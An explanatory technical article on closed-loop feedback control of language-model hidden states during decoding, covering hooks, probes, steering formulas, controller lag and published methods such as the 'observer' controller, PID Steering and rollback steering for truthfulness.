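# Closed-loop feedback control of language model hidden states during decoding

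## How a language model generates text, and how its hidden states can be read and changed

Closed-loop control of hidden states is a way of correcting a language model while it writes. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Software running beside the model can read these numbers and change them before the model goes on to the next token. When each change depends on what the software has just read, the model and software form a feedback loop, like a room and the thermostat that controls its temperature.

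Steering changes a model's hidden states as it generates text, which leaves the trained weights alone and avoids the heavy computing that retraining requires. Retraining can also make a model less fluent or worse at unrelated tasks, as *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) points out. But steering usually adds the same push at every token. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tokens already fit the desired behaviour, so the push achieves little there, while the displacement accumulates until the prose suffers. A controller could measure whether the text has drifted and push only where it has.

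In February, *observer* (Malone, 2026) presented an open-source controller that shrinks a model's hidden states whenever a signal meant to measure instability rises. In April, the second version of *observer* (Malone, 2026) withdrew the central claim because the controller was not effective on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and the signal turned out to measure something other than instability. Both the design and its failure depend on how these models compute.

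### One decoding step

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". If the program running the model picks "all", it appends the word to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. From the second run onwards, the model conditions on its own output as well as the prompt, and it treats both the same way.

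Each such run is a decoding step. It begins with a table that has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the newest token's row and combines it with information about the token's position to form a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. An earlier draft of the same textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), puts the number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. The vector stays the same length throughout. It had 512 entries in the original transformer, the design on which nearly all current language models are based, and has several thousand in the models Malone had in mind.

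A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back, twice over:

a = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = a + FeedForward(Norm(a))

Here h is the layer's input vector and h_next is its output. Attention is the only component that brings in information from earlier tokens; the feed-forward part works on this token alone. The vector for one token after one layer is called the hidden state, or activation, and the running sum across layers is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to this sum, anything added at layer 10 remains in it at later layers unless one of them cancels it.

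Norm stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. The first two steps turn (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) into the same vector, roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the normalised copy doesn't depend on the original vector's overall size. In the most common design, each component takes a normalised copy of the running sum as input, and the sum itself is normalised only once, after the last layer.

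The model multiplies the final vector by a second table, often the first one reused, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then takes the most likely token (greedy decoding, which Malone used throughout the February experiments) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and feeds the chosen token back into the model.

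### What the model keeps from earlier tokens

Attention lets a change to a hidden state at one decoding step affect later steps. For every token, each layer computes three smaller vectors from the hidden state, called the query, key and value. To process the current token, the layer compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, converts the results into weights, and adds up the values using those weights. A token can therefore draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

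The keys and values of a finished token therefore never change, so a program can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. *Caching*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used model library, gives the example of predicting the 1,001st token, which takes the same information from the first 999 tokens as predicting the 1,000th did. The cache holds keys and values for each layer, and each step appends one new pair per layer. With the cache, the attention computation per step grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. In the page's short generation loop, the program passes the whole prompt through the model once, then feeds in one new token per step.

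When a controller changes one token's hidden state, the change can affect every later token. If the controller alters the state as it leaves layer 20, layer 21 and all the layers above it compute that token's keys and values from the altered state. Those keys and values go into the cache, where every later token can use them. The model ordinarily computes a token's hidden states only once, so it does not go back and compute the unaltered ones.

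### Reading and changing a hidden state

The usual way to read or change a hidden state is with a hook, a function that the programmer attaches to a part of the model. After that part computes its output, PyTorch calls the hook with the output. If the hook returns nothing, it has only read the value and the run continues unchanged. If it returns a new vector, the layers above receive that vector instead of the original. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* documents a version that attaches to every part at once, which is intended only for debugging and profiling. *observer* attaches its hook to one chosen layer instead.

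A single hook can both measure and change the hidden state, and the order of the two steps determines what it measures. A hook that measures the state before changing it takes a pre-intervention reading, while one that measures it afterward takes a post-intervention reading, which includes the effect of the hook's own change.

A hidden state contains several thousand numbers, too many for a controller to act on directly, so the controller needs a probe that reduces them to one number or a few. The kind of probe that takes the least computation is a projection, which multiplies the hidden state h entry by entry with a direction v of length one and adds up the products. The sum is large when h points along v and negative when it points the other way. One common way to find the direction, which Nguyen and colleagues illustrate with refusals, is to average the hidden states over a set of harmless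 prompts and over a set of harmful ones, then subtract one average from the other. Eshraghi and colleagues build their direction from features found by a separate network, and make each projection easier to interpret by expressing it in standard deviations above or below its typical value.

A probe can also be a small trained classifier. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) fits one at each layer from labelled examples. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries and passes it through a function such as the sigmoid, which converts it into a probability that the text is, for example, toxic. Both kinds of probe assume that the property corresponds to a direction. Cheng and Amo Alonso call their version of this assumption rather strict and test it before relying on it.

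Writing to the hidden state mostly follows one formula:

h' = h + αv

The new hidden state is the old one plus a direction v multiplied by a strength α. Take a toy model whose hidden states have three entries, with h = (2, −1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The projection of h on v is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 0.8, or 3.6. With α = 2, the new state is (3.2, −1, 4.6) and its projection is 5.6. The projection always changes by exactly α when v has length one, as it does here. A negative α moves the state the other way. Two other interventions in this literature are removing the direction, by subtracting the projection times v, and multiplying the whole vector by a constant, as *observer* did in its February version.

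| Intervention | New hidden state | Projection on v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, −1, 3) | 3.6 |
| add 2v | (3.2, −1, 4.6) | 5.6 |
| add −2v | (0.8, −1, 1.4) | 1.6 |
| remove the direction v | (−0.16, −1, 0.12) | 0 |
| multiply by 0.4 | (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) | 1.44 |

The middle entry stays the same in the first four rows because v is zero there. Multiplying by a constant shrinks the whole hidden state, including any information unrelated to the property under control.

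### The parts of a feedback loop

In a heating system with variable output, the thermometer supplies the signal, say 18 degrees, and the dial supplies the setpoint, say 20 degrees. The error is the setpoint minus the signal, here 2 degrees. The gain is how much heat the controller supplies per degree of error. With a gain of 500 watts per degree, it supplies 1,000 watts, and that heat is the action. If somebody opens a window, the room cools. Control engineers call an outside influence like this a disturbance. As the temperature falls, the error grows and the controller increases the heat, even though it has no information about the window.

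Each part has a counterpart in the loop that Eshraghi and colleagues run over a language model. The signal is the standardised projection of the current token's hidden state. The setpoint is the projection they want, where zero means the average over their calibration data. The action is a push αv of fixed size, and the controller sets only the probability of applying it at the current token. For example, with a baseline probability of 0.2 and a gain of 0.1, an error of 1.5 raises this probability to 0.35, before a further term accounts for recent errors. The disturbance covers the token-to-token fluctuation that steering does not explain.

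Other controllers omit or modify one of the parts. Malone's February controller uses thresholds instead of a setpoint. It does nothing below the first threshold. Above that threshold, it multiplies the hidden state by a fixed factor for a few tokens. Cheng and Amo Alonso specify a permitted range for the probe's score. They leave the hidden state unchanged while the score is within the range, and when the score leaves it, they compute the smallest change to the hidden state that brings the score back.

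If a timer replaces the thermometer and heats the room from six to eight every morning, the control is open-loop. This can work well if the room behaves as expected, and it cannot overcorrect because it does not respond to the temperature. Steering with a constant α is also open-loop. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, holding chosen neurons at a constant value often disrupts the task because the value does not adapt to the situation. The paper instead recomputes the strength at each moment from the difference between a target and a measurement. To steer height, for example, it sets the target to twice the initial height. Cheng and Amo Alonso make the same criticism of fixed steering of text, which is applied without checking whether the goal has already been met.

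If closed loop means that the intervention depends on what the software measures during the run, steering with a vector fixed in advance from training prompts is open-loop, even if control theory was used to construct the vector. Nguyen and colleagues argue that ordinary steering with a difference of averages is already a feedback controller of the simplest kind, in which the correction is proportional to the error. Their algebra supports this, but the error is an average over two sets of training prompts and is not measured on the text the model is currently writing.

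### From layer to layer, and from token to token

A feedback loop can run across layers or across tokens. Within a single decoding step, a loop across layers measures the hidden state after one layer, corrects it, and measures again after the next layer. Cheng and Amo Alonso use this kind of loop, and the feedback in Nguyen and colleagues' design also passes from each layer to the next. A loop across tokens makes one measurement and one decision per token, usually at a single layer. Eshraghi and colleagues use this kind, as does Malone, and closed-loop control during decoding normally refers to it. The subscript t counts layers in *LiSeCo* and tokens in *Right Token, Right Time*.

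A loop across layers has one fixed computation between each layer and the next, and it finishes before the model chooses a token. In a loop across tokens, the model runs its remaining layers, chooses a token and processes it before the next measurement, so the signal changes with the content of the text as well as with the controller's actions. This loop also acts late. Malone's controller, for example, measures at one token and intervenes at the next. A loop across tokens can, however, respond to drift that builds up over a sentence, which a loop confined to one step cannot track. The two loops can work together. Eshraghi and colleagues describe their loop across tokens as determining when to steer, and layer-wise control as determining how much.

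### How a change returns to the signal

Token-by-token controllers are prone to measuring the effect of their own intervention instead of the model's own state. In the three-number example, suppose the setpoint for the projection is 5. Before the intervention, the reading is 3.6 and the error is 1.4. After adding 2v, the reading is 5.6 and the error is −0.6. A controller that takes its reading after the intervention will therefore stop adding v, although without the intervention the projection would still be 1.4 below the setpoint. *observer* took its readings after the intervention. Malone reports a sawtooth pattern in which scaling the hidden state down could lower the signal, at which point the controller stopped intervening and the signal jumped.

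Eshraghi and colleagues read the hidden state before changing it, which avoids that error, but the signal still depends on the controller's earlier changes. The keys and values computed from an altered state stay in the cache, and the model uses them to process the next token. The change may also have affected which word the model chose, and that word is now part of the text. Eshraghi and colleagues include this dependence in their mathematical model, where the next token's alignment equals a fraction of the current alignment plus a constant, the effect of any steering, and noise. They note that the controller's responses can cause oscillation or drift in such a loop. A single run also can't show what the signal would have been without the intervention, because the model never generated the text that would have produced it.

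## Choosing the signal to measure

If a signal rises for reasons unrelated to the fault, the controller will disturb text that has no fault, however well the rest of the loop is tuned. Most signals in use take very little compute. They differ more in how much labelled text they need and how closely they follow the behaviour under control.

### Signals in use

For their standardised projection, Eshraghi and colleagues compute:

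ŝ_t = (h_t · u − μ) / σ

Here u is a vector of length one that points towards the desired behaviour, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the projection over calibration text. If μ were 3 and σ were 2, the projection of 3.6 in the three-number example would become 0.3. Standardising lets them choose a setpoint (theirs is 0.75) without knowing the scale of a particular model's hidden states. Computing the projection takes 5,000 to 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, about a millionth of what the model needs. Finding u takes more work because it requires collecting 200 texts that show the behaviour and 200 that don't.

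Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Two equally likely candidates give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 0.06. Entropy needs no labelled text and almost no extra computation, since the model produces the probabilities anyway. However, they arrive too late to intervene at a middle layer on the same token. Entropy also has the weakness of being high wherever the text could reasonably continue in several ways. Eshraghi and colleagues tested two entropy rules against their own signal and describe entropy as only loosely related to the behaviour they wanted to change.

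Bharadwaj (2025), in *Adaptive Activation Steering for Efficient LLM Reasoning via Closed-Loop PID Control*, set out to cut redundant passages from a small model's mathematical reasoning. A single token rarely shows whether a passage is redundant, so the June 2026 version of the method averages the layer-20 hidden states over a chunk of 24 tokens and gives the average h̄ to a logistic classifier:

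p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h̄ + b)))

The weights w and the offset b come from labelled chunks, and p is the estimated probability that the chunk is redundant. Bharadwaj describes the added computation as negligible compared with a decoding step. Averaging makes the signal respond more slowly to changes. The classifier is also unlikely to work outside mathematics without new labels.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable property. Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, steer a model that writes music. They take the 32 features with the largest weights in their steering vector and average the strengths f_j:

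f̄ = (1/32) Σ f_j(h)

They didn't use the number of active features as the signal because they expected it to make the controller jump between full action and none. Their controller adds 1.9% overhead to fixed-strength steering with the same autoencoder, not counting the autoencoder itself, which both methods run. Eshraghi and colleagues avoid running an autoencoder during decoding by summing the directions of ten features beforehand and projecting the hidden state onto the sum.

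### How *observer* computes its signal

Projections, classifiers and feature averages all require collecting examples of the behaviour first. Malone's signal, which needs no examples, measures how badly the newest hidden state fits the pattern of the last few, on the theory that generation becomes harder to predict when it destabilises.

*observer* first multiplies the hidden state by a table of random entries, each +1/8 or −1/8, which leaves a vector z of 64 numbers. The table stays the same throughout the run, and a random projection of this kind roughly preserves lengths and angles. It takes as much arithmetic as 64 ordinary projections, still a tiny share of the model's own. *observer* then looks for a 64 × 64 matrix A that carries each state in a window of eight tokens to the next:

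z_t ≈ z_{t−1} A

It leaves the newest state out of the fit, predicts it from the one before, and compares the prediction ẑ with the actual z:

relative distance = |ẑ − z| / (½|ẑ| + ½|z|)

cosine distance = 1 − (ẑ · z) / (|ẑ| |z|)

divergence = 0.7 × relative distance + 0.3 × cosine distance

In two dimensions instead of 64, a prediction of (3, 4) and an actual state of (4, 3) have a relative distance of 0.28, a cosine distance of 0.04 and a divergence of 0.21. In Malone's February runs, the divergence averaged between 0.70 and 0.78. A prediction of the right length with a divergence of 0.70 points about 50 degrees away from the actual state, so the predictions were poor even on ordinary tokens.

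They could hardly have been good. The matrix A has 4,096 entries. Malone counts seven transitions in the window, and each supplies 64 equations, which makes 448. (The published code appears to use only six, because leaving out the newest of eight states leaves seven states with six steps between them.) Infinitely many matrices fit so little data exactly. *observer* picks one by ridge regression, which penalises large entries:

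(XᵀX + 0.01 I) A = XᵀY

The rows of X are the earlier states of each pair and the rows of Y are the later ones. With this solution, the prediction is always a weighted sum of the rows of Y, which are states from the last few tokens. Any part of the new state that no such sum can reproduce therefore counts as error, and a new word or sentence will often introduce such a part even when nothing has gone wrong.

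The controller does not act on the divergence alone. It computes a composite score and averages it over three tokens:

score = 0.70 × divergence + 0.15 × max(0, spectral entropy − 0.75) + 0.10 × max(0, high-frequency share − 0.30) + 0.05 × |change in effective rank|

Spectral entropy measures how evenly a signal's power is spread across its frequencies, and the high-frequency share is the fraction of power in the top fifth of those frequencies. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the recent hidden states occupy. Malone chose the score's weights by judgement. In one February run, the divergence term contributed about 0.50 of an average score of 0.535, so the other terms added little.

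The two spectral terms were also mistaken, because the February code ran a frequency analysis along the entries of a single hidden state, whose order is arbitrary. A frequency analysis needs values in a meaningful order, such as time. For example, the vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has all its power at the highest frequency, but reordering it as (1, 1, −1, −1) leaves no power at that frequency. Malone conceded in February that the order had no inherent meaning but defended the result as an easily computed fingerprint of the activation. Malone withdrew that defence in April, because shuffling the neurons changes every spectral number while the activation stays the same. The corrected code collects hidden states over a window of tokens, analyses each entry along time and averages the power over all entries. As a self-test, it also shuffles the tokens in the window to confirm that the spectrum changes.

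### What the divergence signal tracked

In February Malone asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to give a common wrong explanation of how aeroplanes fly and then debunk it. The highest readings clustered at the boundaries between parts of the answer, in all three controller configurations:

| Token | Text | Place in the answer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | full stop and blank line | end of the wrong explanation | 1.018 |
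| 33 | "De" | start of "Debunking:" | 1.128 |
| 84 | full stop | end of the debunking paragraph | 1.085 |
| 103 | full stop and blank line | just before the next heading | 1.022 |
| 104 | "Correct" | start of "Correct explanation" | 1.120 |

The prompt asked for these changes of topic, so none of the spikes marks a fault. The controller may have contributed to the readings at tokens 33 and 104, since it had triggered one token before each and was already scaling the hidden state. But Malone found the same pattern in observation-only runs, where the signal spiked at the starts of words, at punctuation, between items in numbered lists and between units of meaning. The April version concludes that the divergence measures surprise in the prose, and that a controller acting on it works against normal writing.

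The signal is unsuitable as an alarm because it spikes on ordinary features of good prose. The word "surprise" slightly overstates the evidence, because Malone inspected the highest readings by eye and did not compare the divergence with a direct measure of surprise, such as the probability the model gave the token it chose.

### Reading a property and changing it

Even when a signal follows the fault, the controller also needs an intervention that changes the behaviour. Pushing the hidden state along the direction that the probe reads often works badly, because that direction depends on the noise in each entry as well as on the difference between the groups. Suppose that hidden states have two entries, and that true statements differ from false ones by (1, 5) on average. Within each group, the first entry has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 5, and the two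 vary independently. The best linear detector divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 0.2. It gives the first entry more weight because that entry is less noisy. Pushing along the detector's direction therefore mostly changes the first entry, although true and false statements differ mostly in the second.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap in three open models. They compared directions ranging from a detector of this kind to the plain difference of averages, setting the strengths so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model towards true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of averages, but for sentiment the two steered about equally well.

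Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested whether the gap closes with more training and larger models. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, and covered six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000, and four families of tasks. Xun trained a classifier to read the target variable from the hidden states, then added the classifier's direction to the hidden state and measured how much the correct answer's score rose relative to the highest-scoring alternative. Xun also added random directions of the same size to estimate how much change to expect by chance.

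By step 1,000, the classifiers were nearly perfect at every model size, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, pushing the hidden state along the classifier's direction could not be distinguished from random pushes. In four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, the push moved the model away from the correct answer. It helped in one, but that effect was gone by the next checkpoint. Stronger pushes gave similar results. During training, the component of the hidden state along the classifier's direction grew by up to 57 times. At the final step, the effect of a push was at most about 0.11% of that component in the three largest models.

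These results show that a direction that is excellent for reading can be useless for steering, but they don't establish a general rule. Xun tested one kind of push at one place in the model, on narrow question formats, and other interventions might have moved the same answers. In the two largest models, the measurement noise exceeded the largest effect found anywhere in the study, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed. Chance alone would also put about two of the 48 combinations outside the usual range.

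Other work finds the gap between reading and steering in models after training. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of using a readable signal of correctness to steer a model. None changed the answers as intended, though the evaluations were small. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 2 2B that perfectly separated questions about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") from questions about real ones, but adding it made the model fabricate more answers. Another direction in the same model showed whether it would wrap its JSON output in code markers, and adding that direction prevented the wrapping on every query. The angle between separately built reading and steering directions did not predict whether a behaviour could be steered, so steering has to be tested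 directly.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain some of this variation. To a first approximation, they show, the effect of a push on a concept is a product of three factors:

- capacity, or how sensitive the model's output is to movement in that direction;
- responsiveness, or how much room the context leaves for the concept's words to gain probability;
- alignment, or how well the push matches whatever promotes the concept at that point in the text.

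All three factors change with the context, and poor alignment can reverse the effect, so that a push towards a concept suppresses it. This is a serious problem for a feedback controller with a fixed direction, because the same correction can help at one token and harm at another. Shafran and Geva obtained better directions by restricting their classifiers to the part of the hidden state that the output is sensitive to. The median steering effect rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, with a 3% loss in detection.

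A controller can also measure the hidden state along one direction and push it along another. Bharadwaj measures it with the classifier and pushes along the difference between the average hidden states of redundant and necessary chunks. Using separate directions can make a push less likely to bring the measurement taken afterward to its target without improving the text.

### Checks before closing the loop

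Before a signal controls anything, it should predict the outcome that matters, such as a wrong answer or an insult, on prompts that weren't used to build it. The readings should come from shadow mode, in which the controller logs its decisions but changes nothing. Malone's roadmap included a test of whether divergence differed between correct and incorrect outputs, but the controller was built first. A partial result in April showed that most high readings came from normal writing. An analysis of a different outcome, whether a small push would change the next token, shows why shadow mode matters. It first gave an AUROC of 0.80, but some of its inputs were non-zero only at tokens where the controller had acted, which revealed the outcome.

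A signal should also predict better than token position, which is known without any measurement. After Malone repeated the analysis with shadow-mode readings, a classifier using many features reached 0.86 on a prompt about the water cycle, but token position alone reached 0.80. Position probably did well because Malone counted a token as changed if the steered and unsteered texts differed there, and once one word differs, the words after it tend to differ too. The divergence signal was not the best single predictor on either of the two prompts, and Malone never compared it directly with simpler signals.

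Entropy is a harder baseline to beat than position for signals meant to catch errors. Sadeghi and Becker compared entropy with a hidden-state probe on factual questions that a model had not answered correctly at first. The probe was better at identifying which questions the model could get right on another attempt, but no better at telling hesitant errors from confident ones. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) used hidden-state probes to predict early in a chain of reasoning whether the model would converge on an answer. The probes beat a baseline of simple output statistics, including entropy, by an average of only 0.035 in AUROC, and the best probe reached about 0.615. A controller acting on that signal would often interrupt reasoning that was going to succeed.

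## When a measurement can be acted on

A usable signal also has to reach the model in time. Malone's controller reads the hidden state at token t, computes a scaling factor from it and applies that factor at token t+1. Malone calls this one-token delay "the correct architecture for causal control" because nobody can intervene on a state before observing it. If so, every controller that runs across tokens must respond one token late. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

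1. A controller cannot respond to a hidden state before reading it.
2. A controller has read the hidden state of token t only once the model has finished processing token t.
3. Its response can therefore reach token t+1 at the earliest.

Step 1 is true. The conclusion also depends on step 2, which Malone leaves unstated and which is false for a hook on a middle layer. *observer* attaches its hook to the eighth layer from the end, so seven layers run after the hook. The hook could compute a score from the state of token t and scale that same state before passing it on.

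Malone's own design also conflicts with Malone's rule. *observer* chooses the scaling factor for token t+1 before the model has computed that token's hidden state, so the controller decides how to change a state that it has not observed. Steering with a constant vector does the same at every token. Taken literally, the rule would require the controller to read each state before changing it, which would remove the delay.

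The February run with the strongest damping shows the delay. After eight tokens without an intervention, the reading at token 103 triggered the controller, and the first state the controller scaled was that of token 104.

### The order in which a model computes

During decoding, a model computes hidden states in a fixed order, going through all the layers of one token from bottom to top before moving to the next token. An action can depend only on quantities already computed, so a controller can use any measurement from earlier in this order, or from the state it is modifying if the hook reads before it writes.

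Take a model with 28 layers and a controller that acts at layer 20:

| What the controller reads at token t | First token it can change | Lag in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| the state at layer 20, in the same hook | t | 0 |
| the state at layer 12 | t | 0 |
| the state at layer 26, or the probabilities for the next token | t+1 | 1 |
| the mean of the last 24 states at layer 20 | t | 11.5 on average |

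Reading at layer 12 takes two hooks, a lower one that stores the measurement and an upper one that uses it. The model runs eight layers between them, so a slow calculation can finish without delaying the model.

A controller that steers at layer 20 cannot use a reading from layer 26, or the next-token probabilities, to steer the same token, because both are computed from layer 20's unaltered output. The delay depends on where the controller acts as well as what it reads. Bharadwaj's controller also lowers the sampling temperature, which governs how random the choice of token is, from 0.6 to 0.3 as the steering gets stronger. The program applies the temperature at the end of the step, so a controller could set it from the entropy of the same token's probabilities without delay.

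Averaging over tokens adds the same lag at any layer. In a mean over the last n tokens, the readings are between 0 and n−1 tokens old, so their average age is (n−1)/2. Bharadwaj tried chunks of 16 and 24 tokens and chose 24, which raises the average age from 7.5 to 11.5 tokens. If the text suddenly turns redundant, the 24-token mean has moved only halfway to its new value after 12 tokens.

These figures assume that the program updates the mean at every token. If it scores only completed chunks, it uses each score until the next chunk ends, and the average age of the readings rises to 23 tokens. Bharadwaj's pseudocode does not specify how to treat an unfinished chunk.

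Causality forces a delay when the controller reads a layer above the one where it acts, reads the next-token probabilities, or uses an average over past tokens as its signal. When it reads the current state at or below the layer where it acts, any delay is a design choice.

Even without that delay, a full turn of the loop takes at least one token. A hook that reads and then acts at layer 20 cannot measure the effect of its action until the next token. The effect then reaches the reading only through the token the model has just produced, because the altered state and the keys and values computed from it go to the layers above. A controller that reads the next-token probabilities can measure the effect at the end of the same step, but it cannot respond until the next token. The longer the loop takes, the more gently the controller has to respond to avoid oscillating.

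### Projection gates and entropy gates

Eshraghi and colleagues tested both kinds of signal in the same experiment. They use the term "gate" for a rule that chooses which tokens to steer. All their gates act at layer 16 of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the gates use different inputs.

The projection gates measure and steer within that one layer. The program projects the state that layer 16 has just produced onto the probe direction and decides whether to steer. If it steers, it adds the push, rescales the state to its original length and limits the projection on the steering direction to between 0 and 40. Layer 17 runs only after this, so the measurement and the steering apply to the same token.

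Another of their gates measures how badly a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the state. This requires running an extra network at every token, but the gate also measures the state before acting on it in the same step, so a signal that takes a lot of computation can still arrive in time.

The two entropy gates fire when entropy is high or when it has risen from one token to the next. Because they act at layer 16, they must use the probabilities from the end of the previous step. Eshraghi and colleagues note that any entropy rule that runs the model once per token has this one-step lag.

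For example, suppose a model gives "kind" and "stupid" similar probabilities and picks "stupid". The entropy was high at that step, but the gate cannot fire until the model processes "stupid", which is already part of the text.

At the smallest budgets (the share of tokens a gate may steer), the projection gates changed the behaviour two to three times as much as the entropy gates did. Eshraghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the weak link between entropy and the behaviour, but the lag may explain some of it. Their comparison cannot separate the two explanations because the gates differ in both respects. A projection gate fed with readings from one token earlier would show how much the lag alone matters.

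In their main controller, the term for recent errors is a running average, where e is the current error:

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × e

The readings in this average have a mean age of 4 tokens. The controller applies a gain of 1.0 to the current error, which has no lag, and only 0.2 to the average, so it can still respond at once to a token that is far off target.

### Where *observer* belongs

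All four terms of *observer*'s composite score are computed from hidden states at the layer where the controller acts, and none uses the next-token probabilities. A hook could therefore compute the score and act on it at the same token, so the one-token delay is a design choice. The eight-token window behind the divergence does not change this, because the older states are used only to predict the newest one.

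The delay comes from the order of operations Malone chose. *observer* scales the state before reading it, so at each token it must set the scaling factor before it takes the reading. Reversing the order would remove the delay but would also change what the controller measures. The February code already logged the size of the state before and after scaling, so it had access to the unscaled state.

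The three-token average that Malone applies to the score adds lag that no reordering can remove. Suppose the score jumps from 0.4 to 1.0 and stays there. The average is 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 over the next three tokens, so a controller with a threshold of 0.7 triggers on the second token. It first scales the third, because it acts one token after it reads. In general, the average is one token old when *observer* computes it and two tokens old when *observer* acts on it.

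### Buying the delay back

A program can avoid a forced delay by computing part of a decoding step twice. For an entropy signal, it could run the step without steering and measure the entropy. If the entropy is too high, it could then rerun part of the step with the push, so that the push affects the uncertain choice itself. If the controller acts at layer 20 of 28, the program can store the output of layer 20, delete the current token's keys and values from the layers above, and rerun only those eight layers, which are 29% of the total. If one token in five needs a rerun, the extra computation averages about 6%.

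A second pass over one token does not help when a problem appears in the signal only after several tokens. The program can instead delete the recent tokens and generate them again. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) does this to make a model's answers more truthful.

One method trains a small classifier on each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) to tell true answers from false ones, and keeps the 24 heads whose classifiers are most accurate. After each new token, the program averages those 24 classifiers' estimates of the probability that the answer is going wrong. If the average passes a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5, the program deletes the last ten tokens, generates them again with steering on, and keeps steering from then on.

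The strength of the push is the probability of deviation multiplied by a constant between 40 and 80. With a constant of 60, for example, a probability of 0.7 gives a strength of 42.

To delete the tokens, the program only has to cut the KV cache back to the restart point. Each return requires generating ten extra tokens.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with the open model LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. Removing parts of the method shows how much the timing matters:

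| When steering starts | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| never | 66.50 |
| at the next token after the classifiers detect a problem | 62.11 |
| before the answer, if the question alone triggers it | 72.55 |
| at the first token of every answer, with one fixed strength | 76.11 |
| ten tokens before the point of detection | 80.56 |

Steering that began after detection did worse than no steering. Cheng and colleagues conclude that by then it is too late, which is plausible for short answers whose main claim often comes in the first few words. But steering that starts mid-sentence may make the answer less informative rather than fail to make it truer, and for these variants they report only a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness. They also tested only one model and one set of questions.

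Most of the gain came from deciding when to steer. A variant that went back ten tokens but always used the same strength scored 82.08, slightly higher than the full method, but did worse on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

Going back ten tokens causes problems besides the extra computing. A chat program has to either hold back the last ten tokens or let the user see them disappear. An error that began fifteen tokens earlier stays in the text, because the distance is fixed at ten. And if the model has already acted on what it wrote, for instance by sending an email, rewriting the text does not undo the action.

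### Controllers that run from layer to layer

Controllers that work within a single decoding step do not have to wait for another token, because each layer's output is ready before the next layer runs. Three well-known methods of this kind differ in whether they also respond to the current text.

PID Steering, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, takes its name from a standard industrial controller that adds a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. Here r(k) is the difference at layer k between the average hidden states for two sets of training prompts, and the push at that layer is:

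u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i (sum of r over the earlier layers) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

The proportional term K_p r(k) corrects the current difference. The integral term adds up what earlier layers left uncorrected, and the derivative term reduces the push when the difference is already shrinking. For example, if the differences are single numbers, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 at the first three layers, then gains of 1, 0.1 and 0.05 give a push at the third layer of 0.5 + 0.18 − 0.015, or 0.665.

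In what Nguyen and colleagues call the sequential version, they steer the training prompts at one layer before measuring the difference at the next, so each push accounts for the earlier ones. This is feedback, but it happens on the training prompts, and the resulting vectors stay the same whatever the model is writing. Removing a direction with these vectors, instead of adding one, does make the size of the change depend on the current state, but the PID calculation plays no part in that. PID Steering therefore reacts to averages computed beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues call it closed-loop, while Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, describe it as effectively open-loop.

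Skifstad and colleagues' own method, A-LQR, does react to the current run. It adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a classic technique for choosing a series of corrections that keeps a system near its target without pushing harder than necessary. The technique needs a linear description of the system, so they approximate each layer by a matrix A_k, which specifies how a small change in the layer's input changes its output:

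change after layer k ≈ A_k × (change before layer k) + push

From these matrices, they work backwards from the last layer to find a gain matrix K_k for each layer. The gains take account of what later layers will do to a push, which a rule that treats each layer separately cannot do. All of this happens before the model runs. While it runs, the push for the current token is:

u_k = (target_k − v_k · h_k) K_k v_k

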